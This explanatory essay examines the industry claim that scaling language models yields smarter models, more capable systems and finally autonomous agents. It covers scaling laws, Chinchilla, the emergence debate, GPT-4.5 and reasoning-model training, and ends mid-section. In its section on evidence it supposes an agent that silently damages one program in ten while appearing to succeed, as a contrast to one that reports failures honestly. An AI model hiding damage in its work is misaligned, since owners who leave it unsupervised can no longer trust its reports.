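# Does Scaling AI Lead to Autonomy? The Industry's Claim and the Evidence

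## The claim that scaling leads to autonomy, and where it came from

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and its rivals, learn to produce text from enormous quantities of it. Since about 2020, AI companies have made these models larger, trained them on more data and run them on more chips. They have raised money for each new round by arguing that more scale makes models smarter, that smarter models make more capable systems, and that more capable systems can work without a person checking each move. These three steps make up the scaling narrative. Its best-known statements mostly argue for one or two of the steps and take the rest for granted.

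### A coding question and a broken program

Suppose a programmer asks a model why a line of code produces an error. The model offers an explanation, and the programmer decides whether to believe it and edits the file. Now suppose the programmer gives the model a whole program with a fault somewhere in its forty files, asks for a repair and goes home. Most of the field's vocabulary describes what has to happen to get from the first case to the second.

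A model consists of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns input text into output text. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion of them. Training sets their values. In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training software compares the prediction with the actual text and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The texts are called the training data. Compute is the total amount of calculation used to train or run the model, and "scale" usually means some mixture of parameters, data and compute. A model trained on a great many explanations of coding errors can produce another one, which is enough to answer the programmer's question.

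Developers then add reinforcement learning. The model tries tasks, a test or a human rater scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Scoring can be automatic for code, since a computer can check whether a fix passes the program's tests.

So far the model can only produce text. To repair the program, it needs a harness, which is software that lets it open files, run commands and keep notes. An agent is a model running in a loop inside a harness. The model chooses an action, the harness carries it out, and the result becomes input for the next choice. Autonomy is how much the system does, and with what powers, before a person reviews or approves its actions. An agent that pauses for approval after every edit has little autonomy. If the programmer turns off the pauses and lets it release the repaired program overnight, it has much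 more, although the model hasn't changed.

### What would count as evidence

The cleanest evidence that scale makes models smarter is a set of models that differ only in scale, with the larger ones doing better at tasks such as the coding question. Falling prediction error, which researchers can forecast with fitted formulas called scaling laws, is weaker evidence because it matters only if useful skills come with it.

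Putting the new model into an unchanged harness and counting the programs it repairs would test whether smarter models make more capable systems. If most of the improvement comes from a better harness, the systems have still improved, but the narrative is wrong about the cause.

Showing that scaling also leads to autonomy requires a different kind of record, one of what happens when nobody checks the work. For example, one agent might repair nine programs in ten and silently damage the tenth, while another repairs five and reports the other five as unsolved. The first agent is more capable, but many owners would rather let the second work on their code unsupervised.

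### From *The Bitter Lesson* to GPT-3

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), the oldest of the founding documents, makes the most modest claim. It looks back over 70 years of AI research and concludes that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers tend to work as if the computation available to them were fixed, which makes it sensible to build human knowledge into a system by hand. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and over a period only slightly longer than a research project, far more becomes available and the methods that can use it perform better. This comparison of research methods supports, in general form, the step from scale to smarter models, assuming that computation continues to get cheaper. It does not address whether anyone could leave the resulting system unattended.

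A year later, Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) turned the lesson into a theory of intelligence. Branwen, an independent writer, was reacting to GPT-3, which was 117 times larger than its predecessor GPT-2 and could pick up a new task from a few examples in the user's request. The essay's "strong scaling hypothesis" is that once researchers have a network design that scales, they can simply train ever larger versions and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge. Branwen attributed a weaker version to the laboratory DeepMind, in which people must invent the right algorithms for general intelligence piece by piece, though each piece can then be scaled up.

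Branwen argued that a model that predicted text as well as a person would have to understand what a person does. An untrained model needs 8 bits of information to determine each character. Once it has learned that *e* is common and *z* is rare, it needs about 5. Learning which words exist reduces this to 3 or 4, and at around 2 bits the sentences begin to make sense. People given the same task need roughly 0.7. Branwen argued that the remaining gap consists of harder things, such as keeping track of whether someone in a story is alive or dead, or knowing that ice cream put in a freezer does not melt. Each of these has almost no effect on the average. For example, a model that chooses randomly between "he" and "she" does less than 0.02 bits per character worse than one that always chooses correctly. A very small improvement in the average can therefore conceal a large gain in understanding.

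Branwen had long found this argument impeccable but unconvincing, "too much like a magic trick". There might not be enough of the necessary text, or models might spend all their capacity on surface facts. GPT-3 changed Branwen's assessment because its error kept falling along the forecast curve while new abilities appeared. But the curve forecast only the error. Branwen's answer to the question of which abilities a further fall would bring was "I don't know". The same gap between predictable error and unpredictable abilities is present in everything later writers built on the essay.

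An appendix, apparently added later, extends the argument to agents. Branwen argues there that a model trained on human writing, which is full of people planning and acting, learns to imitate agents and will behave as one if given the means to act. His example is SayCan, a robot system in which a language model plans how to fetch a can of Coke. This is an argument for the step from smarter models to capable systems. According to the appendix, the robot "often" fetches the can, which is weaker than fetching it dependably.

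*larger language models may disappoint you*, an early dissent on the forum LessWrong, set out the enthusiasts' case in numbered steps, starting from the premise that error will keep falling with more compute and data and no new concepts. It predicted that larger models would produce text that sounds like abstract reasoning, but that they would remain weak at this relative to their other abilities and little would come of it. That prediction has held up poorly. By September 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, though how much scale contributed to this is a separate question.

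### "The Game is Over"

In May 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a single model that could play *Space Invaders* and hold a conversation. Nando de Freitas, a research director there, responded to a sceptical article by posting, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" (reproduced in The Next Web's *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI*). By "the Game" he meant artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking.

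The slogan sounds like the strong scaling hypothesis, but the next sentence of the post lists the remaining work, and only part of it concerns size. De Freitas wanted models that were bigger, safer, more compute-efficient and faster to run, with smarter memory, more kinds of input and innovative data. A critic could fairly call several of these unsolved research problems. O'Reilly's *Scaling False Peaks* pointed out that Gato had tested something narrower, which was whether one agent could master many tasks and then adapt to more with little extra data. It could, but O'Reilly questioned how far that success generalises to the larger ambition. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the approach, went further in a reply covered by The Decoder's article *Deepmind*, calling the method a use of massive data "as a substitute for intelligence". Neither side was yet arguing about unsupervised work,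 since De Freitas's claim was that scale leads to general intelligence, with autonomy only an implied consequence.

### A ladder and a timetable

Autonomy came to the front in July 2024, when Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff a scale of five levels. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) gives the definitions from the company document:

1. Chatbots, with conversational language
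2. Reasoners, with human-level problem-solving
3. Agents, systems that can take actions
4. Innovators, which can aid in invention
5. Organizations, which can do the work of an organization

According to PYMNTS's summary, OpenAI also placed itself on the first level, close to the second, and said that an agent in this sense could spend several days acting on a user's behalf. The order of the levels fits OpenAI's stated goal of AGI, which it defines as an autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*). Problem-solving comes before action, and action before running an organization, which amounts to the last two steps of the scaling narrative. The framework does not explain what moves a system from one level to the next, and its definitions do not mention scale.

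In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, argued that another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would make it "strikingly plausible" that models could do an AI researcher's job by 2027. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a clever high-school student. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he estimated that training compute was growing by about half an order of magnitude (a factor of ten) a year. Better algorithms, which get the same result from less calculation, were adding about as much again. Allowing for faster investment, he guessed that the combined gain would be a factor of 100,000 in the four years after GPT-4, similar to the gain between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

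The document's treatment of agents is more careful than its reputation suggests. Aschenbrenner expected them to come from "unhobbling", meaning the removal of obstacles that keep a model from using abilities it already has, rather than from larger training runs. A model would need to absorb a company's background knowledge as a new employee does, use an ordinary computer, and think for longer. He estimated that a model in 2024 could sustain a train of thought worth a few minutes of human work, and the aim was several months' worth. His evidence included tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The base GPT-4 model scored 5% on METR's agent tasks. Later training raised that to 20%, and further training, tools and a better harness raised it to nearly 40%. These figures are good evidence that systems can improve quickly, but poor evidence that scale was responsible, because the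 underlying model stayed the same. Aschenbrenner also conceded that unhobbling might stop short and leave the world with "merely expert chatbots".

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, restated the economics of scaling in *Three Observations* (2025). Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. On its own, this implies diminishing returns, because if one increment of intelligence takes ten times the resources, the next takes ten times as much again. The case for investment therefore depends on Altman's two other observations, that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year and that the value of each added increment of intelligence grows faster than exponentially. The essay gives no evidence for the second, although much of the case depends on it.

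Altman was the most cautious of the group about autonomy. He asserted that scale brings intelligence and predicted that agents would follow, but he did not promise that they could work unsupervised. In his essay, he imagines a software agent that can handle tasks of up to a couple of days, as a fairly junior colleague would, but still needs "lots of human supervision and direction". He expected the gains to come from running a thousand or a million such agents.

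### The claim in 2026

The same three-step progression now appears in financial communications. In January, OpenAI's chief financial officer described a flywheel in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026). In this cycle, compute yields more capable models, these yield better products, and the revenue pays for more compute. The next phase, Friar wrote, is agents that "run continuously, carry context over time, and take action across tools". Friar's main evidence is that OpenAI's compute and revenue each grew about tenfold from 2023 to 2025. But a company needs compute to serve its customers, so the two would rise together even if no product had become more autonomous.

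OpenAI has also qualified the middle step, at least on cost. Its *Building abundant intelligence* attributes efficiency partly to the system around the model, since managing context better stops agents from repeating work.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the stock-market filing by OpenAI's main rival, reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", with AI improving the next generation of AI. Aschenbrenner had pointed to the same feedback two years earlier. In Friar's flywheel, money from customers pays for larger models, whereas in the loop Mowshowitz describes, AI advances the research itself, which makes autonomy a cause of further progress as well as its result.

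### Helps, suffices, suffices by a date

People use the same words for three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that, other things equal, more scale gives better models. Sutton's argument requires little more than this. A stronger claim is that scale is enough, so present methods can lead to autonomous systems without any new idea. Branwen's strong hypothesis is a version of this claim about intelligence, and it assumes that a scalable design already exists. The strongest claim adds a date, as Aschenbrenner did, so it also depends on money, chips, electricity and data arriving on schedule.

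Evidence against one of these claims is often not evidence against the others. If 2027 ends without an automated AI researcher, the predicted date was wrong, but scale may still be enough. Marcus objects to the claim that scale is enough, and someone could fully accept his objection while expecting larger models to be far more useful than smaller ones.

Writers also use "scale" to mean different things. Aschenbrenner counted a more efficient algorithm as additional "effective compute", and Altman counted the computation a model uses while answering as a resource. Both choices are defensible for forecasting, but they make the claim that scale is enough harder to refute, because a new idea that saves computation then counts as more scale.

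### Multiplying the steps

A chain of plausible steps can be less plausible than any one of them. Suppose an investor gives each of the three steps in the scaling narrative an 80% chance of holding. If the steps are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

The three steps are unlikely to be independent. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks, for example, can make a model both smarter and better at acting in a harness, so success at one step makes success at the next more likely. If each step holds 80% of the time and the steps always fail together, all three hold 80% of the time. Success at one step could also make success at another less likely. A more capable system takes on work that reviewers find harder to judge, and its mistakes may do more harm, which would make it harder to leave unsupervised. In the extreme case, where no two steps ever fail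 together, the three 20% risks add up to 60%, and all three steps hold only 40% of the time. The chance that all three hold is therefore between 40% and 80%, depending on how the steps are connected.

Even the correct figure would only be the probability that the argument holds, and its conclusion could be true even if the argument fails. Autonomous systems could be developed with little reliance on scaling, and the METR results that Aschenbrenner cited show how that might happen.

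### Able to work alone, and allowed to

The last step of the narrative conflates an AI system's ability to work without supervision with permission to do so. An agent may be able to repair a bank's payment software overnight, while the bank still requires an engineer to approve every change because the bank is responsible for any losses. Where the law requires a person's signature, better models alone would not remove that requirement. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that social choices or regulation could slow adoption in medicine and law.

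People sometimes also let a model act on its own before it can do so well. Branwen observed that when OpenAI first opened access to GPT-3 in July 2020, people almost immediately began showing it driving web browsers, though it could then write only basic web code. They gave it that control because the experiment was easy and interesting, and had little evidence that the model would use it well.

For this reason, it is unreliable to infer what a system can do from the autonomy people grant it, or to predict that autonomy from test scores. For example, Friar's *The Work Now Within Reach* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, but that people still set the research priorities and judged the results. Friar did not say whether people keep those tasks because the agents do them badly or because OpenAI wants a person to decide.

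## What larger training runs buy

The step from scale to smarter models has been measured the most of the three steps in the scaling narrative. More compute lowers a model's prediction error, and lower prediction error raises its scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Researchers have measured the first effect across many orders of magnitude. The second is less consistent, and most of the dispute about scaling concerns it.

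### From compute to prediction error

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Its prediction error, which researchers call the loss, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one would have a loss of zero. If it always gave that token a probability of one half, the loss would be 0.69, and at one tenth it would be 2.30.

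Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. They found that the loss follows power laws, in which multiplying a resource by a given factor always multiplies the loss by the same, smaller factor:

L ∝ N^(−0.076)

L ∝ D^(−0.095)

L ∝ C^(−0.050)

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and C the training compute, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Each law holds when the other resources are not the bottleneck. If a laboratory gets ten times as much compute and divides it well between model size and data, the loss falls by about 11%, since 10^(−0.050) is about 0.89. A hundredfold increase cuts the loss by 21%, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

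The lines stayed straight across eight orders of magnitude of compute, which encouraged enthusiasts, but their exponents imply steeply diminishing returns. The network's design mattered little. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* would predict roughly this, at least for variations on a single type of network.

Kaplan and colleagues expected the lines to bend eventually. Some of what people write is unpredictable even to a perfect model, so the loss cannot reach zero. They also found that their laws for compute and data would contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop-days, although they warned that this estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. A petaflop-day is a day's work for a machine doing a million billion calculations a second. Within about two years, the industry had come close to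 that point with DeepMind's Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model that used nearly 7,000 petaflop-days. It got further partly by changing how it divided its compute.

### A quarter of the size, four times the text

The 2020 results implied that a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Many developers followed this approach. GPT-3 and Gopher differed greatly in size, yet both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

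Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, revisited the question at DeepMind by training over 400 models. They noticed that Kaplan's team had used one schedule for every run, including the rate at which training makes smaller and smaller adjustments. This made short runs look worse than they needed to. With schedules matched to the length of each run, the best policy was to increase size and text equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each for ten times the compute. They summarised the results in a formula:

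L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L, N and D mean the same as before. E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the additional loss from having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the loss from training on a finite amount of text. The constants A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

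To test the policy, the team used the same compute as Gopher to train Chinchilla, a model with a quarter of the parameters, on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. This is strong evidence that developers had been making their models too large for their training budgets, though it is weaker as a controlled experiment because the team also changed some other training details and had only these two comparable runs at large scale.

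The published constants were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered the results of 240 training runs from the colours of the points in one of DeepMind's charts and fitted the formula again. Margins of error as narrow as the original ones would have required about 600,000 runs. One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed that the fitting software had stopped too early. The corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. They support Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the original constants implied about 70.

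The corrected formula also shows that little of the loss is left to remove. The table applies it to the two DeepMind models and to a hypothetical model with ten times Chinchilla's compute. Rounding affects the last digits.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla | Ten times Chinchilla's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion | 221 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion |
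| Unavoidable loss (E) | 1.817 | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Penalty for finite size | 0.050 | 0.081 | 0.055 |
| Penalty for finite text | 0.132 | 0.075 | 0.049 |
| Predicted loss (L) | 2.000 | 1.974 | 1.921 |
| MMLU score | 60.0% | 67.6% | unknown |

Under this formula, ten times the compute lowers the total loss by under 3%, far less than the 11% in the earlier example, because this formula includes a minimum possible loss and Kaplan's law doesn't. The part of the loss above that minimum still falls by a third. The gap between Gopher and Chinchilla is even smaller, at 1.3% of the total, but Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU, which no one could have guessed from the two losses alone.

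### Smooth error and sudden abilities

As Branwen's example of "he" and "she" showed, a rare skill can appear with almost no effect on the average loss. Kaplan and colleagues gave the same warning, comparing the loss to economic growth, where the smooth total doesn't show which technologies produced it. A model with a lower average loss can also do worse on some tasks. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher but did worse on MMLU's questions in college mathematics, formal logic, econometrics and moral scenarios.

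Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. If many abilities are like this, a laboratory planning a larger run can forecast the loss without knowing what the model will be able to do.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo answered in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from how the tests were scored. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model's chance of getting each digit right is independent of the others. If that chance rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. A test that gives credit only for fully correct answers shows almost no ability and then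 a sudden jump, even though the underlying skill improved gradually.

Schaeffer's team tested this on arithmetic with models from the GPT-3 family. When only exact answers counted as correct, the models seemed to acquire the skill abruptly as they grew. When the team instead counted how many tokens separated each answer from the correct one, scores for the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. A larger set of test questions showed that even the small models did better than chance. The team also looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, and found that over 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. They also made abilities seem to emerge abruptly in image models by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

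This explains a large share of the reported jumps, but probably not all of them. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, concludes that scores that give partial credit smooth out some jumps but not others. In some cases, training runs that differ only in their random starting point split into two groups, one with the ability and one without it. Averaging many such runs produces a gradual curve that doesn't match any individual run.

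The mirage result makes progress from scaling look more predictable, which helps anyone planning a larger run. But all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter in use. A program with one wrong character may not run at all, and it helps its owner little to know that it came closer to working than last year's program did.

### Predicting the test score

Since 2023, researchers have tried to forecast test results directly. The usual method, which *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes, fits one curve relating training compute to loss and another relating loss to the score on a particular test. Errors in the first curve carry over into the second.

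*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model* (2025) relates test accuracy directly to training compute, without using the loss. It reports that if developers keep the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, a simple power law in compute describes the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. This is a better result than the emergence debate might have suggested.

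Performance on individual tasks is less predictable. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that some tasks improve steadily with scale, some level off and some get worse. It proposes forecasting these patterns with a neural network trained on data from earlier training runs. Across 66 tasks, the network's forecasts of accuracy were off by 1.99% on average, compared with 3.56% for the standard S-shaped curves. These errors are small, but the method needs a record of how earlier models did on existing tests, so it cannot forecast a skill that nobody has measured yet.

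The training data also affects a model's abilities in ways that the loss does not capture. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models trained on the same mixture of data have similar abilities once they reach the same loss, even if their sizes and designs differ. Models trained on different mixtures can reach the same loss with different abilities. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that training after pretraining can shift test scores substantially without any change in pretraining compute. Forecasts based on compute therefore work best when a single laboratory keeps its data and training methods the same, but developers change these often.

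### Trends that are not laws, and the supply of text

In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), Gary Marcus argued that scaling laws, like Moore's law about computer chips, are observations that may stop holding, rather than laws of physics. He was right that they are empirical, and Kaplan's team had itself said that its trends must level off. But an empirical trend can last long enough to be very valuable, and his argument doesn't show when this one will end.

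Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then both at Princeton, argued in *AI Scaling Myths* (2024) that scaling laws forecast how well a model predicts text, but that no comparable law exists for the abilities users care about. They considered it unclear whether models could do much beyond the tasks represented in their training data. If models couldn't, more data would eventually stop helping. They also expected developers to run short of cheap text and to face commercial pressure to build smaller models.

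The supply of text limits how far developers can follow Chinchilla's recipe. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with a trillion parameters should train on 21.2 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters on 216 trillion. The larger model would need most of the usable public human text, which Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put at roughly 300 trillion tokens in *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024). They expected developers to exhaust that stock between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued.

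A shortage of text would make progress harder before stopping it altogether. By the corrected formula, a trillion-parameter model trained on only a quarter of its ideal amount of text would have a loss about 1% higher. That increase is roughly 70% of the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla, which is noticeable but far from enough to end progress. The formula is not very reliable at such sizes, and it doesn't account for the quality of the text or the option of generating more with a model.

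### GPT-4.5 as a test of size

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg then reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. That month Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a prominent early believer in scaling, told Reuters that the gains from scaling pretraining had plateaued. In a lecture in December he said that pretraining as the field knew it would end, because compute keeps growing but the supply of internet data does not. A year later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the age of scaling had given way to an age of research. He still expected more scale to help, but no longer thought that a hundredfold increase would transform everything.

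OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time. Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, said it had about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. OpenAI did not specially train it in long step-by-step reasoning, so it is the closest thing to a public test of the effect of size alone.

The best single measure of the result is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI notes that models reach nearly full marks on most tests within one to three years, so no single test can track progress for long. The index jointly estimates the difficulty of many tests and the ability of many models, and places them on one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. One point on the index has no meaning by itself, but Epoch AI publishes curves that convert an index value into an expected score on a given test.

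In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 and GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model from nine months earlier, scored 128.8. The uncertainty ranges do not overlap, so the larger model was a clear improvement by this measure. GPT-4.5 also scored about two points above the trend line for leading models without reasoning training, so its gain was in line with those of earlier models of its kind.

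GPT-4.5 looked like a failure because of the competition. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, had already reached 142.7 in December. Seven weeks after GPT-4.5, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which was far cheaper to use and scored 137.5. The reports of late 2024 were therefore right that larger pretraining had become a worse investment than the alternatives. Many readers also concluded that AI progress itself was stalling, but the reports supported that much less well.

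### What happened next

GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after March 2023, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Progress accelerated once the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. From then on, the best score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 a year for leading models without reasoning training. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September 2026. Even this leading model improved unevenly, scoring a record 170 on mathematics tests but 164 on software engineering, where it trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, at 167.

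Models also improved on tests built to resist memorisation. In each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. François Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that OpenAI's o3 solved 3% of the puzzles. Eighteen months later, GPT-6.2 Astra solved 95.8%, according to ARC Prize foundation results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Developers could train for the test because they had known the puzzle format since 2019, when Chollet published the original version. Even so, such a large rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that models of this general kind can only repeat what they have read.

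Mathematics provides the clearest answer to the question Narayanan and Kapoor left open. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart (see The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*). In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Anthropic also refuted it, and its paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* credits an internal Claude model with finding the core algorithm without human input. None of these solutions could have been in the training text, because nobody had found them before.

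In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge steered the approach, and Claude did much of the later work. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Four years earlier, Chinchilla had done worse at college mathematics than the model it otherwise outperformed, and nobody could have predicted the Riemann proof from Chinchilla's loss curve.

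### How much of this belongs to pretraining

These results show that the systems became much smarter, but not whether larger pretraining was the cause. Testing that would require comparing models that differ in size but get the same later training and use the same amount of computation when answering. Near the frontier, only the leading laboratories could afford that comparison.

Smaller model families offer a rough substitute, because their members share a developer and a release date and differ mainly in size. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder models of September 2024 score 87 with half a billion parameters, 102 with 1.5 billion, 107 with 3 billion, 113 with 7 billion, 116 with 14 billion and 119 with 32 billion. Meta's Llama 3.1 models score 115 with 8 billion, 125 with 70 billion and 129 with 405 billion. Each larger model in a family scored higher, although neighbouring scores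 have overlapping margins of error and the gains mostly shrank as the models grew. This is about the best public evidence for the modest claim that scale helps.

For a time, other changes improved frontier models more than larger training runs did. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, reported that OpenAI had built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If that is right, later training and longer reasoning raised one pretrained model's score on the index from 129 to 150. The move to the much larger GPT-4.5 had added only 9 points. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably used less total training compute than GPT-4.5, yet beat it on many useful tasks, such as coding and search. In Epoch's view, OpenAI could not easily have given GPT-4.5 the same later training, because that training requires a lot of testing and experiments cost more on a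 larger model.

Pretraining on more data did not guarantee a lead either. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI's Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any previous model, but assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Its index score of 147 in July 2025 was slightly below that of o3, from three months earlier. Some observers blamed weaker algorithms, which would mean that scaling helps only developers that also have good algorithms.

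Epoch AI's comparison of 14 points a year with 6 doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training. For simplicity, it treats every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the faster trend also includes any gains from larger or better pretraining from 2025 onwards. An earlier Epoch AI analysis also placed the acceleration in April 2024, five months before the first version of o1. Still, Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning had not targeted. This suggests that training after pretraining drove much of the acceleration, though Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data on WeirdML V2.

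By 2026 the leading companies were investing in larger pretraining runs again. SemiAnalysis reported that OpenAI had fixed earlier problems with pretraining. Epoch had predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6, unlike GPT-5, would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributed the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" and reported a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The announcement is good evidence that OpenAI still considered pretraining worth a large investment, but it does not show how much pretraining contributed to the model's performance.

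Outside measurements don't settle how much the extra pretraining contributed. Epoch's trend line, fitted to models released up to June 2026, pointed to a score of almost 166 in mid-September, and GPT-6 Astra scored about that. The model kept the frontier on its existing trend. Without the extra pretraining, progress might have slowed, or other methods might have kept it going. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, found a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol on AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. Most of the improvement came from a fall in the hallucination rate from 92% to 51%, while accuracy rose only modestly. That rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly, so it falls when the model declines to guess. If extra pretraining mainly stores more knowledge in a model, one might have expected more of the gain to come from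 correct answers.

The gains from scale and the gains from better methods may not be neatly separable. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that many past improvements to pretraining reduced the loss by more at larger amounts of compute. Suppose such a method saves a small laboratory 10% of its compute and a large one 70%. The large laboratory's advantage comes from the method and its greater compute together, and a small-scale test would have made the method look hardly worth adopting.

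## Progress that did not come from larger models

If SemiAnalysis is right about the base model behind OpenAI's reasoning models, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning added about 20 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Developers have also found ways to get a given score for far less money. This progress could confirm the first step of the scaling narrative or replace it, depending on what counts as scale and how much the newer methods still need a strong pretrained model.

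### Attempts, a checker and an adjustment

A verifiable task is one whose result a computer can check quickly, such as a sum with a known answer or a program with tests. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was the first prominent model to learn to reason at length from such tasks. OpenAI disclosed little about the method, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and described its training method. Academic groups have since used similar methods on smaller models.

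*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run of typical size. At each step, the software drew 512 mathematics problems and had a 14-billion-parameter model attempt each one 16 times. A checker scored the answers, and the software adjusted the model's parameters to make the successful answers more likely. Over 200 steps, the model made about 1.6 million attempts.

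Their training method, which DeepSeek researchers introduced, compares each attempt with the others on the same problem. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct and a correct answer earns 1 point. The average is 0.25, so a correct attempt is 0.75 above it and a wrong one is 0.25 below. These differences set the direction and relative size of the adjustments to the model. If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, there are no differences and the model learns nothing from that problem. Training therefore needs problems that the model already solves sometimes but not always.

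Nobody has to show the model how to reason. If it succeeds more often when it checks its work, training makes checking more common, and answers tend to grow longer. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord notes that R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. An updated version released in May 2025 used about 23,000.

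### New skills, or old ones made dependable

*Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a common view that reinforcement learning mostly turns a model's rare successes into regular ones. The trained model does better than the original when each gets a few attempts at a problem, but the original often catches up when each gets many. On this view, the ability came from pretraining.

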